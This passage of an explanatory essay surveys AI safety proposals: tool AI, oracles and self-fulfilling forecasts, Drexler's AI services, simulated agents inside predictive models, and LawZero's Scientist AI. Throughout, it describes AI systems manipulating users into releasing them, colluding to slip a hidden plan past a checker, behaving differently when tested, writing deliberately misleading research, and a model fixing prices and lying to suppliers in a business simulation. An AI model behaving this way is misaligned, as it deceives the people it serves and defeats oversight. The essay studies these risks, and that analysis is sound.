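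He pressed the point in a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, and that one trained to prove theorems could far surpass humans without having any aims in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI system affects the world, so calling its work intellectual doesn't make it safe. Ngo also proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said a user could give it the real world as its hypothetical, and one line of code could then carry out its plan.

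Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought a fairly shallow system might prove a hard conjecture by combining a vast number of memorised patterns with a deep search. He said this would be a plausible way to save the world if all it took was a machine-readable proof. A program can check such a proof without anyone understanding it.

Most plans have no such checker. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky also imagines showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They could not tell that cold air would come out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. He concludes that if people can foresee everything an AI system's plan will do, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

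That conclusion is too strong. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. In his own example of the Rubik's Cube, anybody can check a 20-move solution by making the moves. His objection is much stronger for plans whose effects are spread across a society or a living body, and those are the plans for which people would most want a superhuman adviser.

### Armstrong's reply: the tool as part of the plan

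In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a good search for plans will often lead to the AI acting as an agent. A plan has to use the resources of whoever asked for it, and these include the AI itself, perhaps their most capable resource. For almost any goal, a high-scoring plan would therefore be to let the AI pursue that goal directly. The plan might do this indirectly, through a complicated arrangement with that side effect, or by leading people to consult the AI so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it was in effect acting through them.

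One reader objected that a tool should stop when its task is done, just as Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong had already argued that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not prevent the plan from turning the tool into an agent.

He is right about that, but a person can reject a plan that openly asks for control. The danger is that people will miss the request or be happy to grant it. Developers already turn chat models into agents because the agents are useful.

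### A plan to end a disease

Suppose a health ministry asks a tool for the plan that will leave the fewest malaria cases in ten years on a fixed budget. The tool recommends releasing mosquitoes with an added gene that stops them carrying the parasite, and making some changes to local health services. Harm could arise at four points, although the tool itself never acts.

| Step | What could go wrong | What a reviewer would see |
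|---|---|---|
| Defining the goal | The tool counts only recorded cases, so closing rural clinics improves the score | A steep fall in cases |
| Forecasting | The data include nothing about the gene spreading to other species | A confident forecast with no warning |
| Searching | Releases work best if the tool's own weekly forecasts trigger them without approval | A line about an automated release schedule |
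| Summarising | Training favoured summaries that reviewers liked, and doubts made them less popular | A clear and persuasive page |

A careful official could find the clinic problem by asking why cases fall, and could ask how much worse the plan would be if staff approved each release. The gap in the data is harder to find because nothing in the plan points to it. A trial on an island, the kind of feedback Karnofsky wanted, might reveal it but would miss harms that took decades to appear.

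The first three problems can arise without an intention to deceive. Reviewing the plan does reduce the risk, since an agent with the same faults would already have released the mosquitoes. But *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. After 40 sensible schedules, few officials would read the forty-first closely. The essay also argues that tools will lose out to agents anyway, partly because waiting for a person is slow.

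### Whether advice is chosen for its effect

Karnofsky and his critics disagree most about the last row of the table. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer can't follow the instruction "explain the plan to the user" until somebody specifies what makes one explanation better than another. A program that chooses its words to produce good outcomes may give false explanations when those lead to better outcomes. If it instead chooses its words for accuracy, it may still pick a prediction that comes true because people believed it.

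A commenter on Karnofsky's post imagined a patient asking a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Another reader objected that this could happen only if the program chose its answer and its wording together for their combined effect, and that a well-built tool would not do this.

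Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) likewise points out that advice can be optimised for what will happen if the client follows it without being optimised to make the client follow it. Suppose surgery cures 90 per cent of the patients who have it but only 20 per cent agree to it, while tablets cure 60 per cent and 80 per cent agree to take them. A program scored on the cure rate among patients who follow its advice recommends surgery, which scores 0.9 against 0.6 for tablets. A program scored on the share of all patients cured recommends tablets, which score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 against 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for surgery. The second program could raise its score to about 0.86 by frightening 95 per cent of patients into surgery, but this would not raise the first program's score.

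Whether a tool has an incentive to manipulate people depends on how its developers score it. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

### Oracles

An oracle is a highly capable system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered how to confine an oracle physically, which questions would be safe to ask, and how it might manipulate the people it talked to.

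Karnofsky objected to treating an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, because his proposed tool would have no motives to contain. Assuming that an oracle is an agent is still useful as a worst case, especially if Soares is right that AI systems develop wants as they become more capable. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can easily check some kinds of answers. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even a perfectly obedient oracle could serve a malicious owner.

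*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models the worst case, in which an oracle chooses one answer from a list and at least one possible answer would eventually persuade people to release it. Release earns the maximum reward, so an intelligent oracle that maximises reward will give that answer whatever the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke then look for scoring rules under which the oracle would not do this.

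### Self-fulfilling predictions

Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can be unsafe because its forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors stay calm if an oracle puts the chance at 50 per cent or less. If it gives a higher figure, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 times in 100.

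The oracle's penalty is the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 20 per cent is accurate, and its average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A forecast of 99 per cent is also accurate, because it causes the run, and its average penalty is only about 0.01. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy therefore does best by making the forecast that destroys the bank.

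The same scoring discourages useful warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that become *self-negating*, meaning that people act on them and prevent the harm. If an oracle correctly warned that a bank had a 90 per cent chance of failing, and the central bank then rescued it, the oracle would receive a penalty of 0.81 even though its warning had helped save the bank.

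### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. On most occasions the system shuts down with a reward of zero before people see its answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic checker then waits to see what happens and scores the forecast. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the outcome, S is a scoring rule that gives the best average result to an honest forecast, and I is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise.

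The oracle must answer without knowing whether anyone will read the answer, but its reward depends only on the case where no one does. In the bank example, it does best by saying 20 per cent. If it said 99 per cent and the answer were erased, no depositor would panic and its average penalty would be about 0.78. It also gains nothing from persuading people to release it, because it earns no reward when people read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of which events affect which others. No path leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

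Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

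That is the drawback of the design. By the same formula, a published forecast for this company would come true only if it were 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle will always answer 6. The design gives a slightly wrong answer to an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit, but the right one to a regulator who wants warning of a danger in time to prevent it.

There are other limits:

- **Questions must have checkable outcomes.** If somebody asks whether a treatment works, the ministry must actually test it when an erasure occurs, or the oracle has no reason to answer well.
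- **Nobody may ask again after an erasure.** If people put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.
- **The checker must be secure.** A system that could manipulate it would not need to predict anything.

The design therefore suits forecasts better than plans. A plan to end malaria does nothing unless somebody carries it out, and an automatic checker could hardly test a plan that is kept secret. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system plans with, so users never lose a real answer.

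All these results assume a system that maximises the reward its developers define. The CoinRun agent shows that training can produce a system with a different aim, and a scoring rule can't remove the incentives that aim creates.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, does not depend on the oracle's motives in the same way. It can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. For instance, to find the most promising research project, people could let it pick one from a list, fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. Its choices can still be self-fulfilling, since a project may succeed because the oracle's choice brought it funding.

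Splitting a long answer among several such oracles can undo the protection. If people trust any message of up to 5 bits, they might get a 10-bit answer, one of 1,024 possibilities, by asking two oracles for half each. The combined answer could be harmful even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people could check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

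### Drexler's AI services

Drexler applies the idea of bounded systems to the whole of AI development. His report describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a task for people. Together they could eventually do everything expected of a superintelligent agent, without any single system pursuing goals across every field. His example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe is translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it produces the translated text.

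Drexler expects AI services to include the development of new services. Many separate tools would automate parts of AI research and speed it up, with people choosing what to build. Agents would be among the products, but progress would not depend on them. In the usual story, by contrast, an AI system rewrites itself and grows rapidly more powerful.

In the malaria case, one service might propose genes, a second might predict their side effects and a third might look for faults in the plan, while officials compared the results. This would help the officials more than a single tool could, because the third service would not necessarily make the same mistakes as the first.

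Soares objects that any service strong enough to matter will contain a dangerous general reasoner. Drexler's division of labour partly answers this, since a powerful component can work on one bounded task without controlling the rest. But a collection that can build a new service for any task on request is general by almost any definition, so Drexler's proposal does little to cap generality. It works only if no part of the collection, and no combination of parts, has a lasting aim of its own.

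Yudkowsky doubts that dividing work among AI systems would help once the systems were clever enough. In one of his examples, a system that secretly wants staples produces designs, and a system that secretly wants paper clips checks them. The designer could hide a plan for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them, and the checker would let it through. Drexler had argued that collusion among superintelligent oracles is fragile and easy to disrupt, and that conditions can make it more or less likely. Drexler seems right about services that differ from one another and cannot exchange messages, since each would have to guess that the others would join in.

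Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, give malicious people new abilities, and produce seductive or addictive products. He also calls for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a group of services.

Collusion and shared mistakes are now harder to rule out than Drexler had reason to expect, because developers often build many services on one general model, as Google DeepMind has done with Gemini. If the planner and the critic are the same model with different instructions, they are likely to overlook the same things. To get the protection Drexler describes, a ministry would need a separately developed critic, and would have to pay for a second system even though the first could do both jobs.

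## Goal-directed agents simulated inside predictive models

Anyone who distrusts an oracle's motives could use a base model instead, since pretraining doesn't reward a model for the effects of its text. But people wrote most of a base model's training data, usually to achieve some goal, so the model can write what a person with goals would write even if it has none of its own. If somebody acts on that text, or connects the model to software that does, the effect may be much the same as if the model had those goals.

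### Why a predictor has to model aims

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story partly written by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model must track what each of them wants and what David knows that Linda doesn't. It needs the same skill to continue an argument on a web forum.

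In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model is a simulator and the characters in its text are *simulacra*. Earlier writers had sorted AI systems into agents, oracles and "genies" that carry out orders. Janus argued that language models fit none of these categories, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a thief and his victim alike. The characters can plan and deceive, and they disappear when the scene changes.

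If Janus is right, a better predictor doesn't have to produce more ambitious characters, because it must predict foolish people as accurately as clever ones. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They also expect a pure predictor to make the best guess at each step, without choosing early words to make later ones easier to predict. Such a system would lack the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, which makes some oracles dangerous. They think developers have a better chance of training a system to predict than of giving it a complicated goal, because prediction is a very simple objective.

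In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described what chatbots do as role play, which raises the question of whether some other agent is playing the role. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much agency the model has beyond the Assistant. The rest of the model could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, or it could be an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and might one day stop.

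In an intermediate case, an AI system could pursue a goal without a hidden schemer behind its characters. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, and the model learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole pursues longer conversations, although none of its characters cares about them. Checking each character separately would not reveal this goal.

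### Imitating a harmful character

A prompt gives a predictor evidence about who is writing. If a document opens like an email from a fraudster, the most probable continuation is more fraud, and a better predictor will write more convincing fraud. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces LawZero's worry about implicit agency partly to imitation, since a system that imitates people's writing may also pick up drives such as self-preservation.

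Fine-tuning can change the character too, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer. They compare training a model to write insecure code when the user asks for it with praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which encourages acting rather than bullying.

Commercial chatbots have taken on ugly characters. Anthropic cites xAI's Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Fiction about machines is another likely source of such characters. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants. They also wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which was about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example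 in writing about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

The researchers had already supplied the idea of a secret, so the answer is poor evidence that Claude wants paperclips and better evidence of what a model guesses an AI would want. Marks and colleagues add that assistants in the early stages of this later training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

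Harmful characters are probably the easiest of the dangers to study, because they have human faults such as resentment or paranoia. Anthropic calls the patterns of activity that control such traits persona vectors. Both prompts and fine-tuning shift these patterns, so developers can look for a change of character in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers.

### How writing about AI changes later models

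If the Assistant is a character, anything a model reads about AI systems may change how the model plays it. Marks and colleagues describe two experiments in which models adopted a behaviour after training on descriptions of it, with no examples. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that it adds certain notes to the code it writes only during evaluations. The model began adding the notes when there were signs that it was being tested.

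The second experiment is more troubling because the model learned from a false description of itself to behave differently when tested. If the habit had been harmful, the ordinary checks before release would have missed it.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts through the rest of a model's training. Marks and colleagues report that, in this test, adding pretraining text about badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding text about well-behaved AI made it behave better. This supports the suspicion of Kutasov and colleagues that models fall back on science fiction where safety training is sparse. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy. Developers can write stories about admirable AI systems and add them to the data, including some about traits that fiction rarely gives to machines, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

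The remedy has to compete with a growing supply of other material. Chatbot transcripts and news reports about chatbots' failures end up on the internet, and developers train new models on them, so one generation's bad reputation could become part of the next generation's character. A cap that permits only predictors doesn't prevent this, because models learn from this material during a stage of training that the cap still allows.

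### Predicting what a misaligned AI would write

A predictive model can also be dangerous when it imitates an author that does not exist yet, such as a future AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, a model asked for excellent work becomes more likely to predict what an AI would produce, and the AI it simulates may be misaligned.

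GPT-3.5 showed a mild form of this when it wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended with a line saying that an AI writer had written it. When asked for the author at the top of the page, it gave the name Sophia. The model had been fine-tuned, which might have made it more likely to mention AI. But AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, which gives a predictor trained on recent text more reason to attribute a remarkable paper to an AI.

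Suppose a user in 2026 gives a powerful predictive model the top of a web page dated December 2036. The page is titled "A full solution to the alignment problem", and endorsements from well-known researchers follow the title. The user hopes the model will continue the page with what people will have worked out by 2036.

The model first has to infer whether the date is real. A page from 2036 cannot be in its training data, so the most likely author may be someone in 2026 writing a story or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. One version often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. Given only a title promising a full solution to alignment, another version wrote that there was no single solution. When the prompt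 also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model claimed to present a full solution but only described what the report would cover. Developers could reduce this problem by marking every training document with its true date and web address, or by training on documents in chronological order.

If the model treats the date as real, it has to estimate what the world of 2036 is like, since that determines who writes such papers. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

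| World in 2036 | Probability of that world | Chance that such a paper appears in it | Share of predicted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research without superhuman AI | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| An aligned superhuman AI does it | 9% | 1 in 10 | 60% |
| A misaligned superhuman AI pretends to help | 1% | 1 in 2 | 34% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total. If the user had asked for a routine progress report, which is about equally likely in all three worlds, the misaligned AI would have written 1 per cent of the predictions. Asking for something that people rarely achieve raised its share to 34 per cent. The model still has the same objective and is still making its best prediction, but in about a third of cases that prediction will be a paper designed to mislead whoever reads it.

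A predictive model's guess at what a malign superintelligence would say doesn't need to be very good to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher who tries hard to say exactly what such a superintelligence would say. Taking that person's advice would be unwise, even though the person has only human abilities.

### Whether careful prompts can exclude the misaligned author

The user could add details that make superhuman AI less likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider adding evidence of a nuclear war after which surviving alignment researchers keep working for years in a world that can't build advanced AI. But the prompt can contain only reports of the war, which a powerful enough AI could fake.

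This limits how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to the war and 1 in 1,000 to the survivors solving the problem. The honest story then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the model also assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to there already being a misaligned superintelligence that would fake both the war reports and the paper, that explanation is ten times as likely as the honest one. Each further detail lowers the probability of the honest story but barely changes that of the fake one.

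Hubinger and colleagues go through several other repairs:

- **Many short projects.** Users could ask for many small pieces of research over short periods, each of them likely enough to be safe. But the risks add up across runs. With the 34 per cent share in the table, three independent runs would produce at least one paper by the misaligned AI about 71 per cent of the time. Feeding the results of one run into the next makes matters worse, because a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of a machine.
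- **Old data.** Developers could train only on text from before advanced AI, when the model would have had less reason to believe that a superintelligence existed. They would lose a lot of useful data.
- **Human text only.** Developers could remove everything AI systems wrote and hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. A misaligned AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
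- **Smaller requests.** Users could ask only for work that people could plausibly have done.

Smaller requests look the most dependable. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prompting a predictive model cannot, on its own, safely produce work beyond the ability of any conceivable human society. They still regard careful prompting as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from language models. A cap at that level would allow AI research assistants but rule out the superhuman AI scientists that many people hope for.

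They also argue that the danger is greatest if the model predicts that misaligned AI will be common, which a good model will do only if that is a real prospect. Predicting the future is then safe mainly when the future was going to be safe anyway. To do better, users have to describe worlds that are better than the real one is likely to be, for instance with more cooperation between developers, but still not too improbable. More alignment research now should help a little, since it makes human success more plausible.

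### A simulated reasoner that wants to influence its readers

In the 2036 example, the predictor accurately reports what a hypothetical author would write. More strangely, a reasoner inside the prediction might work out that somebody is using the prediction and change what it says to influence them.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example that involves only human characters. Suppose a company lets a language model run it by simulating an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. After enough oddly specific questions, the simulated Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation and that his answers are running a real company. It is unclear what he would do then. They suggest keeping the prompts plausible, because a character who notices nothing unusual has no reason to act differently.

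Paul Christiano made a much more general argument in 2016, about an idealised predictor that uses the *Solomonoff prior*. This prior gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data so far and, like Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, halves the weight for each extra bit of length. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

That last feature causes the problem, as Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose the predictor has to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then find the person. This second program might be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions could be simpler to describe than one room. A third could simulate a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve and build a simulation of ours.

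Those beings might care about what happens here. They could make accurate predictions until the predictor came to rely on them, then give a false one when somebody was using it to make an important decision. Xu estimates that specifying a universe that produces such beings takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes. A program that picks out one important decision in our world needs at least about a million bytes, so specifying the extra universe adds very little length by comparison. The beings would also look for important decisions themselves, so the program wouldn't have to describe them.

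One objection is that a program that gives honest predictions and later switches to manipulative ones should be longer than one that stays honest. Xu answers that the switch needs no extra code, because the beings simulated inside the program decide on it themselves. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that beings from one simple universe might outweigh the rest, or that only a few would care about any particular decision.

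Cole Wyeth once rejected the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the argument requires so much of the other universe. That universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about places they can never visit. Each important moment that passes without interference also makes the hypothesis less likely.

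A neural network has limited computation for each answer, which helps because, unlike the ideal predictor, it cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one reader proposed limiting the ideal predictor's running time in the same way. Another replied that a search through efficient programs might instead find a compact reasoner with goals of its own, which could predict well for as long as it liked before making an error that served those goals. The reply also applies to neural networks, at least in principle, and one cannot tell from a good record of predictions whether a predictor is honest or waiting for the right question.

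### How far the simulated agent reaches

The usual replies to these worries, each partly true, are that a simulated agent lasts only as long as its text, that it can only write, and that whoever writes the prompt controls it.

Marks and colleagues have evidence for the reply about how long the agent lasts. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. Outside a conversation, the Assistant was absent and the model behaved much like a base model.

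But another of their tests suggests that the Assistant's preferences can carry over into text written as someone else. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out the odds of a dice roll, and if it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the *user's* message at the point where the coin lands, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. A learned habit of avoiding harmful text could explain this without any deeper preference, but the bias still appeared outside the Assistant's own words and was absent before the later training.

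Anyone can easily make a simulated agent last longer by adding scaffolding that carries its notes into the next prompt, so that the model continues as the same character with the same plan. Some kinds of harm require only a single text, such as a misleading alignment paper, which can do damage after the simulation of its author has ended.

For a similar reason, simulated agents aren't limited to writing. Marks and colleagues report that early assistants needed no training beyond the base model's. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave a base model 14 sample conversations, and it continued the pattern as a helpful assistant. To make such an assistant an agent, a developer only needs to add scaffolding, the software that lets it take actions. While running a simulated business for profit, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied to suppliers to cut costs. Bengio and colleagues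 acknowledge that their safety guarantees cover goals arising inside a predictor but don't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

The reply about control is strongest for ordinary uses, since a good prompt usually produces the character its author wants. It is weakest for the most ambitious uses, where the model has to infer how something so impressive came to exist. People with bad intentions can also prompt for a harmful character as easily as a helpful one. Heavier reinforcement learning may make the prompt less important. Marks and colleagues expect it to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character, although they saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less useful.

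A ban on goal-directed training would leave a gap unless it also limited what people ask a predictor to do and what software they connect to it. LawZero hopes to close part of this gap through the training data, by labeling most text as somebody's claim, separate from statements of fact, so that its predictor is less likely to imitate whoever made the claim.

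## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

Scientist AI is the most developed design for a general system without goals of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, outlined it that year and published a formal safety argument in July 2026. LawZero would keep the breadth of today's language models and most of their training data, but change how it presents the data to the model and what it rewards. Nobody has yet built Scientist AI at full scale, so the case for it is mostly theoretical.

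### One sentence through the design

Suppose the website of a company called Greenleaf claims that "our herbal tablets are safe to take with any medicine". A base model trained on this claim would learn to write similar sentences, but Scientist AI would process the claim in several stages. The company and the numbers in this example are invented.

The process starts with *contextualization*. Software rewrites the claim as "Greenleaf's website stated in 2024: our herbal tablets are safe to take with any medicine", which is true even if the tablets are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*, and they treat claims in scientific papers the same way. They reserve a separate syntax for plain facts, meaning direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the syntax for a whole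 source at a time, so nobody would have to check individual sentences.

The *Predictor* is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior that favours simple explanations and updating on every record in the data. Suppose 10 per cent of herbal tablets are safe with every medicine, 90 per cent of the companies selling those tablets advertise this, and 60 per cent of the other companies falsely claim the same. If Greenleaf's website makes the claim, the probability that its tablets are safe rises from 10 per cent to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent. A thousand more copies of the claim would barely change that probability, because they all come from Greenleaf's marketing.

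No computer could consider every statement that might bear on a question, so a component called the *Explainer* proposes a few unobserved statements that could account for a record. These must include the claim itself, here that the tablets are safe with any medicine. The Explainer might add that the tablets contain a blood thinner, or that Greenleaf never tested them. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system can average over several such sets to improve its answer. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the arrangement as one in which a neutral estimator checks what a generator proposes. It also gives the Predictor practice with questions of fact in subjects such as psychology, where the data contain little except people's claims.

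A patient asks whether the tablets are safe with warfarin, a blood thinner. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, sends the question to the Predictor in the syntax for facts, and the Predictor returns a 5 per cent probability that they are. Before releasing this answer, the scaffold runs a check called the *guardrail*. It has the Predictor estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by at least a threshold that people have chosen.

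A warning about warfarin makes harm less likely, so the scaffold releases the warning. But if somebody asks whether a certain dose would kill a relative who takes warfarin, an answer might raise the probability of a death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This is a rise of 2.3 in log-odds, so with a threshold of 0.5 the scaffold would return "no prediction".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* presents contextualization as a way to keep models from adopting bad behaviour described in their training data, since a system that learns only that somebody said something is less likely to repeat it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that chatbots already reject the flat-Earth theory despite the posts promoting it. Bengio replied that they still absorb biases that most people share.

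### Consequence invariance

Contextualization addresses goals learned through imitation, but developers could still give the Predictor goals by rewarding it for results. LawZero's second safeguard, *consequence invariance*, means that training never rewards a prediction for its effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to scoring, weight updates and the choice between saved versions of the model. None of these may favour a predictor because of what its answers have caused or what developers expect or want them to cause.

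The rule forbids several common methods:

- reinforcement learning from human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them
- reinforcement learning that rewards a model for what its actions achieve, as developers do with agents
- continuous learning from the model's own forecasting errors after release
- choosing between versions of a model by how well they performed after release.

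Developers may still train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, including what other agents did and what happened next. They may also train it to predict the consequences of its own answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to act foolishly. Ordinary pretraining already comes close to satisfying the rule, but base models can still play villains, so LawZero also needs contextualization.

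A slower feedback loop remains, because if an answer changes the world, a record of the change can enter the next version's training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current version isn't rewarded for this, since it trains only on data that already exist. That removes the incentive within a single training run, but LawZero's staff or customers could still prefer designs whose answers they liked.

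The rule also changes how the system handles self-fulfilling forecasts. In the earlier bank example, where a published forecast of either 20 or 99 per cent would come true, the Predictor gains nothing by choosing the one that causes the run. It estimates what would happen if the scaffold published each figure, and the scaffold chooses between the forecasts that would come true using a criterion people can inspect, such as preferring less harm. If no forecast would come true once published, the scaffold picks one that comes close. This system takes its readers into account, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts a world where nobody reads its answer.

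Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which swapping two futures that are equally likely given the past must make no difference to the predictor. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a published forecast can shift the chance of going up. To steer the number to 5, a predictor would have to push it up from below and down from above. The mirror image of that behaviour steers it to −5. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two alike, so it cannot steer to either. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the definition does not rule out all steering. Bengio and colleagues concede that the definition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule needs more work.

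### The safety bound

Training could still produce a harmful predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Both factors depend on the predictor's *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior. The proof groups predictors into narrow bands by loss.

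**R_shell** concerns networks before training. If we draw many networks with random weights and group them into bands by loss, R_shell is the fraction of dangerous networks in the band where that fraction is highest.

**C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. It is 1 if training never favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss.

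After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most the product of the two factors. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed the product either. With invented values, the bound behaves like this:

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
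| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | None, since the product is 10 |

C_bad can grow even though nobody rewards harm. For example, a network might score well on nearly all the data by assuming that polite, well-written messages are harmless. If training finds this shortcut easily, it will favour predictors that rate a polite manipulator as harmless. Bengio and colleagues expect such accidents to have a small effect, because training contains no direct information about which predictors are dangerous. They suggest checking whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of its updates, helps distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss.

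They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To damage 100 healthy users, it would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each. If 1 predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

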